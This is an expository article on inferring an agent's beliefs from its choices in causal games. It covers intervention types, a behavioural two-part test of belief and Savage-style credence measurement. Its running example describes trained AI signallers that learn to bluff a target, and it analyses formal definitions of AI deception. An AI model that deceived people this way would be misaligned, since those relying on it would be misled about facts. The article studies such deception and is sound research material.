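# Inferring an agent's beliefs from its decisions in causal games

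## Causal games and the problem of reading beliefs from choices

A causal game is a mathematical model of a situation in which one or more agents, each with its own aims, make choices. It takes the form of a directed graph whose nodes are variables. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Each variable represents a fact about the world, an agent's choice, or how well an agent does. Researchers in artificial intelligence use these graphs to work out what would follow from changing part of a situation, and to define concepts such as intention and deception precisely.

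Several of those notions depend on belief. Deceiving someone, for instance, involves causing them to believe something false. But no variable in a causal game represents a belief. The graph shows what each agent can see, do and gain, so we have to infer what an agent believes from what it does or would do. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed ways to do this that rest on different assumptions.

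### The parts of a causal game

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced causal games by extending the influence diagram, an older tool that adds decisions and payoffs to a graph of probabilities. The original influence diagrams have a single decision-maker, so an adversary, as in an example from *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), can appear only as part of the environment. Treating the adversary's move as a strategic choice too requires a multi-agent influence diagram. A causal game also requires the arrows to be causal in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, meaning that they must correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes to set a variable.

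A chance variable takes its value at random, with probabilities that depend on its parents, the variables that have arrows into it. A utility variable gives an agent a payoff that depends on the variable's parents. A decision variable has no probabilities until an agent supplies them. The arrows into a decision, called information links, show which variables the agent observes when it chooses. If a variable has no arrow into the decision, the agent chooses without observing it.

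A policy is the rule that gives an agent's choice, or the probability of each choice, for everything it might observe. Once every agent has a policy, the game becomes an ordinary probability model. The probability of any complete outcome $v$ is a product with one factor per variable:

$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(v) = \prod_{V\ \text{not a decision}} \Pr(v_V \mid \mathrm{pa}_V)\ \times \prod_{D\ \text{a decision}} \pi_D(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D)$$

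Here $\mathrm{pa}$ stands for the values of a variable's parents and $\pi_D$ for the policy at decision $D$. An agent's expected utility is the average, under these probabilities, of the sum of its utility variables. An agent's policy is a best response if no other policy would give the agent a higher expected utility, given the other agents' policies. If every agent's policy is a best response, the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

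### The attack game

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) includes a game that has all of these parts and is simple enough to solve by hand. Its two agents are a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and it knows which. It first chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees this move but not the signaller's strength, and then either attacks or holds off.

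The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for doing what its type prefers, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak.

| Signaller's type and move | Signaller's utility if the target holds off | Signaller's utility if the target attacks | Target's better reply, if it knew the type |
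|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 3 | 1 | Hold off |
| Strong, retreats | 2 | 0 | Hold off |
| Weak, defends | 2 | 0 | Attack |
| Weak, retreats | 3 | 1 | Attack |

In the equilibrium that Sahbane and colleagues describe, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only after a retreat. A strong signaller gets 3 by defending and would get 0 by retreating, because the target would attack. A weak signaller prefers to retreat, but that would earn it only 1 for following its preference, while defending earns it 2 for avoiding an attack. Since both types defend, seeing a defence doesn't change the target's belief that the signaller is strong with probability 0.9. The target therefore holds off, which gives it an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for attacking. The target's plan to attack after a retreat deters the weak signaller from retreating. It doesn't affect the target's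 own utility, because the signaller never retreats.

The signaller's expected utility is 2.9. It would be 2.8 against the same target if the signaller honestly retreated when weak. The difference comes entirely from the one time in ten when the signaller is weak and passes for strong.

The game has another equilibrium, in which both types retreat and the target attacks only after a defence. A strong signaller then gets 2 by retreating and would get 1 by defending, so it too has no reason to switch. The rules of the game alone therefore do not determine what the target infers from a defence.

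### Changing the game before or after the agents choose their policies

An intervention is an outside change to how a variable gets its value. A hard intervention sets the variable to one value and cuts the arrows into it. A soft one replaces its probabilities with new ones. In the standard example, which Levine (2026) gives in *Math for AI safety*, seeing smoke raises the probability of fire, but switching on a smoke machine does not. Likewise, if the signaller were honest, its retreat would show that it was weak, but a forced retreat would show nothing about its strength.

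Games are more complicated because the agents may find out about the change. Hammond and colleagues therefore distinguish pre-policy interventions, which happen before the agents settle on their policies and can be taken into account, from post-policy interventions, which happen afterwards. *Discovering Agents* (2022) describes a post-policy intervention as one that happens without the agents' awareness.

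Whether an agent knows about an intervention before choosing its decision rule can greatly affect the outcome. In the main example of *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system sees only the worker's education. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if lazy. If someone forces the worker to go to university and the hiring system doesn't know, the system keeps its existing rule, and the worker's expected utility can be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5, depending on the original equilibrium. If instead a lottery sends workers to university half of the time, and the firm knows this before it fixes its rule, a degree no longer indicates whether a worker is hard-working. The firm's best response is then to hire everyone,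 which gives the worker an expected utility of 4.25.

Suppose an intervention in the attack game lowers the probability of a strong signaller from 0.9 to 0.2. If it occurs after the agents have fixed their policies, the signaller still defends, the target still does not attack, and the target's expected utility drops to 0.2. If both agents know of the change before they choose their policies, the old pair of policies is no longer an equilibrium, because a target facing a signaller that always defends would now get 0.8 by attacking. The signaller moves first in both cases. As Hammond and colleagues note, the two kinds of intervention differ in the information available to the agents when they decide, not in the order of play.

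Pre-policy interventions are more useful for inferring beliefs, because an agent's decisions can only show what it believes about a change if it can respond to that change. Sahbane and colleagues even define agents by this responsiveness, counting a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extended the framework to interventions that only some of the agents see. In one example directly relevant to belief, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each choose to cooperate or defect. Under the usual payoffs, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Alice alone learns that both will go free if both cooperate. From her point of view, mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, so she may cooperate, while Bob defects as before. The designer of the game can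 bring this about by changing the payoffs and hiding the change from Bob, or by changing them, letting Alice choose her policy, and then changing them back. Alice's reasons are the same in both cases, because she chooses her policy according to the game she believes she is playing.

### What a single choice shows

A standard causal game leaves no room for such a mistake, because Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the probabilities in the game. An observer who knows the equilibrium can therefore calculate what the target should think on seeing a defence. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. Its running example is an AI system that believes a human is testing its capabilities when the human is testing its honesty. Such a system acts on a subjective model, which is the agent's own causal model of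 the world and may differ from the true one. An observer cannot learn the subjective model from the true game, but might be able to infer it from the agent's choices.

Suppose an observer sees the target hold off after a defence. Let $q$ be the probability that the target then assigns to the signaller being strong. Holding off has expected utility $q$ and attacking has expected utility $1-q$. If the target maximises expected utility, the observer can infer only that $q \geq 1/2$. The equilibrium value of 0.9 satisfies this, but so do 0.55 and 1.

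Even this limited inference relied on knowing what the target wants. Suppose a successful attack on a weak signaller is worth $w$ to the target, while sparing a strong one is still worth 1. Holding off now shows only that $q \geq w/(1+w)$. If $w$ is 9, the target must be at least 90% confident that the signaller is strong. If $w$ is 1/9, 10% confidence is enough. An aggressive target that is nearly sure the signaller is strong may therefore make the same move as a peaceable one that thinks the signaller is probably weak.

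The inference also relied on a decision rule, since a target that attacks only when it is certain of success will hold off at any $q$ above zero. And it relied on the target having had a choice. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) treats the case in which the analyst does not know which options a person was choosing from. At one extreme, the observed choice reflects only which options were available and is "silent about preferences". It would also reveal nothing about beliefs, because a target with no means of attack holds off whatever it believes.

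Belief, desire and decision rule thus jointly determine the choice, and an observer who knows none of them cannot separate their effects. More generally, Levine argues that without further assumptions, it is impossible even in principle to recover both an agent's model of the world and its goal from behaviour alone, because many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour. Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence* recounts a limiting case from Eriksson and Hájek, in which a Zen monk has opinions about which mountain stands across the valley but is indifferent among all things, so no bet would reveal those opinions.

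Economists call a quantity identified if the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, and partly identified if they only narrow its range. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) formally defines a feature as identified when any two settings of the model's parameters that generate the same observable choices also agree on that feature. Identification therefore depends on which feature we ask about. If the payoffs are known and the target maximises expected utility, its choice identifies whether $q$ is above or below one half, setting ties aside, but only partly identifies $q$ itself. More choices would help. If an observer could raise $w$ step by step and saw the target begin to attack just as $w$ passed 9, then $q$ would have to be 0.9.

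### Which beliefs, and which choices

Whether the observer needs the exact number depends on what "belief" means. Jackson, in *The relationship between belief and credence*, distinguishes two attitudes. In the everyday sense of belief, one believes a proposition, disbelieves it, or withholds judgement. Credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and the $q$ of the target is a credence. Some philosophers hold that believing something is the same as having a credence in it above some threshold, though they disagree about where the threshold lies. Others hold that neither attitude reduces to the other.

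The difference between credence and belief matters even when the observer knows the credence. Someone with one ticket in a fair 100-ticket lottery should have a credence of 0.99 that it will lose, yet some philosophers deny that they should believe it will lose. In the attack game, targets with credences of 0.55 and 0.9 that the signaller is strong both hold off, but if the threshold for belief is 0.8, only the second believes it.

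Observed choices may reveal only part of an agent's policy. In the equilibrium of the attack game, an observer sees a defence and then no attack in every round. The observer could watch a thousand rounds and never see the target's reply to a retreat, although the target's policy contains one. Those rounds also would not show what policy the target would adopt under other payoffs or probabilities, which the experiment with $w$ requires. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) says that work in decision theory typically assumes the analyst can observe choices in every possible scenario. The paper assumes only a finite number of actual choices from a single problem, and as a result the agents' information is no longer identified. Where a policy randomises, estimating the probability of even one choice takes many repetitions of the identical problem.

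The main accounts of how choices show belief differ in how much of this hypothetical behaviour they use. One, which Sahbane and colleagues use, equates believing a proposition with accepting it: the agent acts as it would if it had observed that the proposition is true, and would act differently if it had observed that it is false. Another, which *General agents contain world models* (2025) traces to Leonard Savage, takes an agent's beliefs to be the probabilities that, together with a utility function, best explain its preferences. The most recent, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), derives a causal model from how an agent's policy changes across many interventions.

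## Belief as acting as if a proposition had been observed

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues introduced the simplest of these accounts in a 2023 paper on deception by AI systems. It makes no use of probabilities. An agent believes a proposition if

1. it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.

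A proposition here is any statement about the values of variables in the game, such as "the signaller is strong". Write $\varphi$ for the proposition, $d$ for what the agent actually does, and $d_{\varphi}$ and $d_{\neg\varphi}$ for what it would do after observing that $\varphi$ is true or false. The agent believes $\varphi$ when

$$d = d_{\varphi} \quad \text{and} \quad d \neq d_{\neg\varphi}.$$

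To apply the test, we therefore need to know what the agent would do if we added an information link from the relevant fact to its decision and kept every other agent's policy the same. We usually can't get this from the agent's existing policy, because it doesn't specify how to respond to information the agent never receives. We have to calculate the best response to the new information, or give a trained system the extra input and let it adapt.

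*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) adopts Ward's definition of deception, which relies on this test, because the definition is behavioural. An evaluator can change a system's inputs and observe how it behaves, without first settling whether it has mental states.

The two-part test also deals well with an old objection to defining belief by behaviour, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) traces to Roderick Chisholm. Two people may both believe that it is raining and behave in opposite ways because one of them likes getting wet, so no list of actions can define the belief. The test instead compares what a person does with what the same person would do after seeing whether it is raining. Someone who loves rain and goes out believes it is raining if they would also go out on seeing rain and would stay in on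 seeing a dry street. For someone who hates rain, staying in can show the same belief.

### The attack game again

Suppose the signaller is weak but defends, as in the equilibrium that Sahbane and colleagues describe. The target holds off. It would also have held off if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. The target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

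The signaller can see its own strength. It defends, and it would do so whether it saw that it was strong or weak. By the same test, then, it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak.

| Agent | Proposition | What it does | After observing that the proposition is true | After observing that it is false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The signaller is strong | Holds off | Holds off | Attacks | Believes it |
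| Target | The signaller is weak | Holds off | Attacks | Holds off | Believes the opposite |
| Signaller | The signaller is strong | Defends | Defends | Defends | No identifiable belief |
| Signaller | The signaller is weak | Defends | Defends | Defends | No identifiable belief |

The signaller knows how strong it is, but against this target it has no reason to let that information affect its move. Its behaviour therefore doesn't show that it is unaware of its strength. Starace and colleagues say that if an agent responds in the same way whether a proposition is true or false, its belief about the proposition is unidentifiable from its behaviour.

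In one of their training methods, Sahbane and colleagues cut the arrow from the signaller's move to the target's decision, so that the signaller could gain nothing by influencing the target. Its only remaining utility came from doing what its type prefers, and it learned to defend when strong and retreat when weak. This signaller passes the test for a true belief about its own strength every time, although it sees nothing that the bluffing signaller doesn't.

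### "Does not believe" is not "disbelieves"

The signaller's missing belief matters to whether it is deceiving. Under Sahbane and colleagues' definition, one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it. The bluffing signaller meets the last condition because it has no identifiable belief that it is strong.

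If we read "does not believe it is strong" as "believes it is weak", the bluffing signaller no longer counts as a deceiver, because it doesn't believe that it is weak. The definition would then exclude the case that Sahbane and colleagues use to illustrate it. Their wording makes this misreading easy. They support the last condition by noting that the signaller does not believe it is weak, whereas the definition requires that it does not believe it is strong. Both statements are true, but only because the signaller has no identifiable belief either way.

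Starace and colleagues run into the same problem when they translate the definition for algorithms. In their version, a deceptive algorithm does not operate as though the proposition is true, and "its behavior would differ if φ were actually true". The added clause makes the definition stricter. The bluffing signaller would behave exactly the same way if it really were strong, so it doesn't count as deceptive. A bluff works best when it looks the same as the real thing, so this clause would tend to exclude the most effective bluffs.

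### Two guarantees and their limits

Starace and colleagues report two consequences of the definition, both with short proofs. The first is that an agent cannot believe a proposition and its negation at the same decision, because believing $\varphi$ requires $d \neq d_{\neg\varphi}$, while believing $\neg\varphi$ requires $d = d_{\neg\varphi}$.

This is a weak form of consistency, because an agent's beliefs can still be jointly inconsistent. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of 100 boxes. You can either open one box and keep the prize, worth 1, if it is there, or walk away with 0.05. Opening a box is worth 0.01 on average, so you walk away. If you observed that the prize was not in box 1, you would still walk away, because each remaining box would have only a 1 in 99 chance of holding it. If you observed that the prize was in box 1, you would open that box. So, by this definition,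 you believe that the prize is not in box 1. The same reasoning applies to every other box. You know that the prize is in one of the boxes, so these hundred beliefs cannot all be true.

The other consequence is that an agent has no false beliefs about what it directly observes. If $\varphi$ is false and the agent observes this, it already acts as it would on observing that $\varphi$ is false, so $d = d_{\neg\varphi}$ and the agent fails the test for believing $\varphi$.

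This comes from what "observe" means in a causal game. An agent that misreads a dial observes a reading, which is affected by the quantity the dial measures, rather than the quantity itself. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) assume that agents are not mistaken about what they observe. They represent an agent's beliefs as its subjective causal model rather than using the two-part test.

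Their example of two football referees shows that the test can attribute the same false belief to agents with different subjective models. The first referee relies on a linesman whose reports are right 99% of the time, and wrongly rules a player offside after one of the rare bad reports. The second has a linesman who is never wrong, but believes the linesman has taken a bribe, and so ignores a correct report that the player was onside and rules the player offside. Both referees act as if they had seen the player offside, and both would have ruled differently if they had seen him onside, so the test attributes to both the false belief that he was offside. The first referee has an accurate model and was unlucky, while the second wrongly thinks that the linesman's report does not depend on where the player was.

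### How little confidence the test requires

The target in the attack game holds off whenever its credence that the signaller is strong is above one half, so it passes the test for believing this at 0.51 as well as at 0.9. An observer would have to change the stakes to tell these two credences apart.

Belief in this sense isn't just credence above one half either, as the other game in the experiments of Sahbane and colleagues shows. A number is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The signaller sees it and sends a report to the target, which then bets on the number. Usually the signaller gains when the target bets correctly, but one time in ten it gains more if the target bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. A signaller that exploits this misreports the number one time in ten. The target still does best to bet on whatever the signaller reports, so it has a false belief in one round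 out of ten.

With three possible numbers, though, the target doesn't need to trust the report very much. Suppose its credences are 0.4 in the reported number and 0.3 in each of the others. It bets on the reported number, as it would if it had seen that the report was correct, and it would bet differently if it had seen that the report was wrong. So in this sense it believes the report, even though it thinks the report is probably false.

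An agent's beliefs, on this definition, also depend on its options. In the attack game, the target could have a third move, sending a scout, which is worth 0.7 whatever the signaller's strength. It would then hold off only if its credence that the signaller is strong was above 0.7, attack only if that credence was below 0.3, and scout in between. Without the third move, a target with a credence of 0.51 believes that the signaller is strong. With the third move and the same credence, it sends a scout. It wouldn't do that if it saw that the signaller was strong, or if it saw that the signaller was weak, so it believes neither.

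### Precautions against unlikely dangers

Precautions are the most damaging cases for the test as a definition of belief. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 0.2% chance that her house will burn down this year. The fire would cost her £200,000, and insurance costs £300. If she cares only about her expected wealth, she buys the insurance, because she thinks the chance of a fire is above 0.15%. She would also buy it if she had observed that the house was going to burn down, and would not buy it if she had observed that it wasn't, so according to the test she believes that her house will burn down.

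The result carries over to deception. Suppose an insurance salesman told her the exact odds and persuaded her to buy. He intended to cause her decision, and would not have made the pitch if she were going to buy anyway. He does not believe the house will burn down. If there is no fire, the belief attributed to her is false, and all three conditions for deception hold. Under these conditions, an honest salesman counts as deceiving every customer he persuades whose house does not burn down that year.

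In the attack game, the test can also attribute to an agent a belief that the agent thinks is probably false. The aggressive target, to which a successful attack is worth 9, holds off only if it is at least 90% sure that the signaller is strong. If it is 80% sure, it attacks, just as it would if it had observed that the signaller was weak, so by the test it believes that the signaller is weak. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value that the agent thinks most probable, so by their definition the target's honest answer to "strong or weak?" would be "strong".

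A defender of the test can reply that these games offer too few options. Someone who knew that her house was going to burn down would move her family and her photographs out as well as buy insurance. If the game includes that option, someone who buys insurance and stays put is not acting as she would if she had observed that there will be a fire, so the test no longer gives the strange result that she believes there will be one. Certainty often calls for more drastic measures than a small risk does, so the two will often lead to different decisions in a game with enough options.

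A problem with this reply is that whether the homeowner believes her house will burn down then depends on how many options the modeller chose to include, which is not a fact about her.

### Acceptance and belief

Starace and colleagues describe the test as replacing belief with acceptance, which means acting as though certain that a proposition is true. Philosophers have long distinguished acceptance from belief. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) summarises L. Jonathan Cohen's view that accepting a proposition means adopting a policy of using it as a premise, without necessarily judging it to be true. We can accept something at will and for practical reasons, but we can't simply decide to believe it. Scientists, for example, accept Newtonian mechanics for many purposes while knowing that quantum mechanics has replaced it.

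Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another. In a given context, we may not accept everything we believe, and we may accept things we don't believe. In his ladder example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you may believe that a ladder is stable but not accept that it is until you have checked it, because a fall would be so bad.

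The two-part test agrees with Bratman about the ladder, provided that the game has enough options. Suppose you can climb the ladder, check it or fetch another one, and you decide to check it. You would have climbed if you had observed that it was stable, and fetched another if you had observed that it wasn't. Checking matches neither, so by this test you accept neither proposition, and the test doesn't detect your belief that the ladder is stable. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) distinguishes a belief, which an agent uses as an unconditional premise, from a working hypothesis, which helps it decide what to check next. If climbing and checking were the only options, you would also check if you had observed that the ladder was unstable, so the test would count your working hypothesis that it is unstable as a belief.

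Cohen's notion of acceptance fits the test less well. An engineer who designs a bridge with Newtonian mechanics already knows that the theory isn't exactly true. Observing that it is false would not change what she does, so she fails the second part of the test and does not count as believing the theory. This is correct, because she doesn't believe it, but she does accept it in Cohen's sense. The test therefore picks out something narrower than acceptance, which is relying on a proposition that one would stop relying on if one saw that it was false.

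### Dispositions and inner representations

Dispositional accounts offer a better philosophical defence of the test. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote two in *AI Wellbeing*. For Robert Stalnaker, to believe a proposition is to tend to do whatever would get you what you want if that proposition and your other beliefs were true. For Ruth Barcan Marcus, it is to be disposed to act as if the proposition were the case, given your desires and circumstances. The first part of the test applies nearly the same condition to a single decision.

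The test considers a single decision, whereas dispositionalists consider what someone would do across many actual and possible situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. A dispositionalist can say that he would speak up if the political climate changed. Likewise, the bluffing signaller would retreat when weak if the target could not attack, so on a dispositional account it may well believe that it is weak. The homeowner would refuse an even bet that her house will burn down, which counts against her believing that it will. Considering more decisions therefore helps with the test's two worst results, but an observer then needs to know much more about what the agent would do.

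Others hold a representational account, on which believing something involves having an inner representation of it that plays the right role in reasoning and action. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue for looking inside large language models. It isn't clear that these models have preferences, they can't collect on bets, and their behaviour consists of producing text, but researchers can read and alter every number inside them. Part of this argument applies better to bare models than to the agents that developers now build from them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe one such agent that planned a Valentine's Day party and invited every resident of a simulated town, which gives an observer much more behaviour to interpret.

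Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for an inner state to count as belief-like. It should be accurate where we would expect the model to know the answer, coherent across logically related sentences, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. They show why accuracy alone is not enough. Other researchers had trained small programs, called probes, to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, and these were accurate on simple factual statements. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that only correlated with truth in the original data.

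Finding a representation of a proposition also doesn't show what attitude the system takes towards it. The system might believe the proposition, want it to be true, give it some probability or merely suppose it (Chalmers, 2025, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*). To find out which, we have to see what the system does with the representation. This is why one of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements is that the system use the representation. One way to check this is to alter the supposed representation of truth and see whether the model's answers get worse.

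Dispositionalists can also reply with an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which an alien moves to the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. We would naturally say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, without knowing what is in his head. People also seem to have beliefs that they don't store separately, such as that there are fewer than 11 planets, fewer than 12, and so on. Representationalists can say that we derive these quickly from something we do store. But if they allow a belief wherever there is a belief-like pattern of behaviour, their view comes close to dispositionalism. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that many accounts of belief require no inner representation, and defend their own as suited to language models.

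In practice, the two views can come close to agreeing about the bluffing signaller. Suppose the signaller is a neural network, and a probe finds the network's strength encoded inside it. If the network has only learned to defend, the encoding has no effect on its move, so the encoding fails the requirement of use, just as the signaller fails the two-part test. If the network also plays other games, in which it retreats when weak, the encoding does guide its behaviour, and both a dispositionalist and a representationalist could say that the network knows it is weak while it bluffs.

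## Belief as the probability that explains preferences

A target that is 51% sure the signaller is strong and one that is 90% sure both pass the two-part test. To tell them apart, we need to know how much each would stake on its opinion. Frank Ramsey showed how to do this in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and Leonard Savage built a general theory on the idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Both start from an agent's preferences between options whose results depend on facts it doesn't know. They then look for probabilities and utilities under which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, and take those probabilities to be the agent's credences.

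### From bets to probabilities

The simplest version uses money. If you would pay up to 90p for a ticket that is worth £1 only if the signaller is strong, your credence that it is strong is 0.9. Ramsey thought this was only roughly right, because people don't value money in proportion to its amount and may enjoy or dislike betting.

The error can be large. Suppose the target gets £1 for sparing a strong signaller and a larger sum for attacking a weak one, and its utility is the square root of the money it gets. If its credence that the signaller is strong is 0.9, it will attack only when the larger sum exceeds £81, because the odds of a strong signaller are 9 to 1 and the square root of 81 is 9. An observer who mistook pounds for units of utility would infer a credence of 81/82, or about 0.988.

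Ramsey's remedy was to measure utility first, using an even chance. The method starts with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. The agent can choose to get the better of two prizes on heads and the worse on tails, or the reverse. If it is indifferent, its credence in heads is one half, and the coin can be used to measure utility. Getting nothing has value 0 by convention, and some small prize has value 1. A larger prize has value 2 if the agent is indifferent between the small prize for certain and a coin toss between the larger prize and nothing. Repeating this step gives prizes worth 4, 8 and 16, and coin tosses between prizes already on the scale fill in the values between them.

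Once the utilities are known, credences follow. Suppose the agent is indifferent between getting $\alpha$ for certain and a gamble that yields $\beta$ if a proposition $p$ is true and $\gamma$ if it is false. Then

$$\text{credence in } p = \frac{u(\alpha)-u(\gamma)}{u(\beta)-u(\gamma)}.$$

When a target is indifferent between a prize worth 9 and a gamble that yields 10 if the signaller is strong and 0 if it is weak, the target's credence that the signaller is strong is 0.9.

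Savage derived probability and utility together. For Savage, an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. *Subjective Expected Utility in Games* (Di Tillio, 2004) retells Savage's example. You have five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth that may be rotten. If you add it, you get a six-egg omelette if it is good and no omelette if it is rotten. If you throw it away, you get a five-egg omelette either way, but you waste an egg if it was good. Throwing it away is in effect a bet that it is rotten.

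Savage's main axioms, in plain words, are these:

1. The agent can compare any two acts, and if it prefers a first to a second and the second to a third, it prefers the first to the third.
2. Where two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states don't affect which act it prefers.
3. If it prefers one outcome to another, it does so whatever the state in which it receives them.
4. Which of two events it would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
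5. It isn't indifferent between all outcomes.
6. If it prefers one act to another, we can divide the states so finely that changing either act's outcome in any one part would not reverse the preference.

Di Tillio regards the first five as requirements of rationality and the sixth as a technical condition, which usually requires something like a coin that we can toss as often as we like. The attack game has too few states to satisfy it, so we add the coin. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, all equally likely. If the target's credence that the signaller is strong is 0.9, it would rather bet on that than on any 921 of the sequences, but it would rather bet on any 922 of them than on the signaller being strong. These preferences put its credence between 0.8994 and 0.9004, and more tosses would narrow the range.

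Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, exactly one probability function represents them in this way. The utilities are fixed too, apart from the choice of zero and unit, as on a temperature scale. This uniqueness depends on representing the agent as maximising expected utility, with a utility for each outcome that is the same in every state. The axioms alone don't rule out state-dependent utility, in which the same outcome is worth more to the agent in some states than in others.

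### Changing the target's payoff in secret

In the attack game, we can use the target's ordinary moves to measure its credence that the signaller is strong. We raise the target's payoff for attacking a weak signaller above 1 and keep everything else fixed. If the target begins to attack after the signaller defends when this payoff reaches $k$, its credence is $k/(k+1)$. For example, a switch at $k = 9$ shows a credence of 0.9.

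The signaller must not know about the change. If it knew that $k$ was 18, it couldn't keep defending regardless of its strength, because the target would attack every defence and a weak signaller would do better to retreat. But if weak signallers always retreated, the target would take any defence as proof of strength and hold off, so a weak signaller would do better to defend. In the only equilibrium for any $k$ above 9, a weak signaller defends with probability $9/k$ and the target attacks half of all defences. A weak signaller's expected utility is then 1 whichever move it makes.

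| $k$ | Target's credence after a defence, signaller unaware | Target's reply, signaller unaware | How often a weak signaller defends, if it knows | Target's credence after a defence, if the signaller knows | How often the target attacks a defence, if the signaller knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | Hold off | Always | 0.9 | Never |
| 12 | 0.9 | Attack | 3/4 | 0.923 | Half the time |
| 18 | 0.9 | Attack | 1/2 | 0.947 | Half the time |
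| 36 | 0.9 | Attack | 1/4 | 0.973 | Half the time |

An observer who made the change openly and tested the target only at $k = 18$ would find the target indifferent and infer a credence of 18/19, which would be correct for the new game but not for the original one. The target must also believe that the signaller is unaware of the change. If it wrongly thought the signaller knew, it would reason as in the last three columns.

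Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, object to measurements that rely on hiding something from the other player. If the signaller thinks the stakes may have changed, that possibility already alters the game. And the signaller can't know that the stakes are unchanged when they have changed, because nobody can know something false.

The method only needs the signaller to be sure and mistaken, though, not to know anything false. Bob is in this position in the prisoners' example of Mishra and colleagues, where only Alice learns of the new payoffs. In experiments like those of Sahbane and colleagues, a researcher could freeze the signaller's trained policy and retrain the target with the new payoff. For the target, the signaller would then be part of nature, like the coin. The objection is stronger for human players, who may suspect that someone has changed the payoffs.

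### Recovering causal beliefs from preferences

To write down an option as one of Savage's acts, we have to say what it leads to in each state. For the signaller's option of retreating, we must decide in advance whether the target will attack. If the signaller has a different view, we have written down the wrong act. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024), *Causality* (Schenone, 2017) and *Subjective Causality in Choice* (Ellis and Thysen, 2022) instead infer the agent's view of what causes what, each from different data about its preferences or choices.

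| | Data | What the theorem recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Piermont | Preferences between interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the signaller is weak, make it retreat" | Equations linking the variables, a probability and a utility |
| Schenone | Preferences between pairs, each made up of an intervention and a monetary bet on the variables it leaves alone | A causal graph, and a probability distribution for each intervention |
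| Ellis and Thysen | How often the agent takes each action after seeing each of many datasets | Part of a causal graph, the variable the agent cares about, and its utility |

Halpern and Piermont divide the variables into those that factors outside the model determine and those that the model's equations determine. A setting of the outside variables is a context. The agent has a probability $p$ over contexts and ranks each action $A$ by

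$$\sum_{c} p(c)\, u\big(M_A(c)\big),$$

where $M_A(c)$ is the full list of values that its causal model $M$ gives in context $c$ after action $A$.

One can infer an agent's causal beliefs when it is indifferent to an added intervention. Suppose the signaller is indifferent between "retreat" and "retreat, and make the target attack". This suggests that it already expects "retreat" to lead the target to attack. It would prefer "retreat, and make the target hold off", which would raise its payoff by 2.

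Their axioms require these indifferences to fit together as the effects of interventions should. Every intervention must leave every other variable with some value, setting variables to the values they already have must change nothing, and effects must not form cycles. The agent must also be certain of the equations, so that all its uncertainty is about the context. A further axiom, cancellation, imposes ordinary consistency on the preferences. If two lists of actions prescribe the same interventions overall in every situation, the agent cannot gain on every swap from one list to the other. Halpern and Piermont prove that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when some causal model, probability and utility represent them.

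The causal model is unique only if the indifference test always picks out a single value. In the attack game, the test does so for the signaller, who cares about both its own move and the target's. This treats the signaller's own move as an ordinary variable, which raises the separate question of credences about one's own acts. The test fails for the target because, once we make the target hold off, its payoff depends only on the signaller's strength, so the target is indifferent between making the signaller defend and making it retreat. The target's preferences therefore can't fully determine its causal model.

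Even when the causal model is unique, the probability may not be unique, because utility can depend on the context in this setting. Suppose we lower the signaller's probability of being strong from 0.9 to 0.5, multiply all its utilities when strong by 1.8, and multiply those when weak by 0.2. Every product of probability and utility stays the same, so every preference does too.

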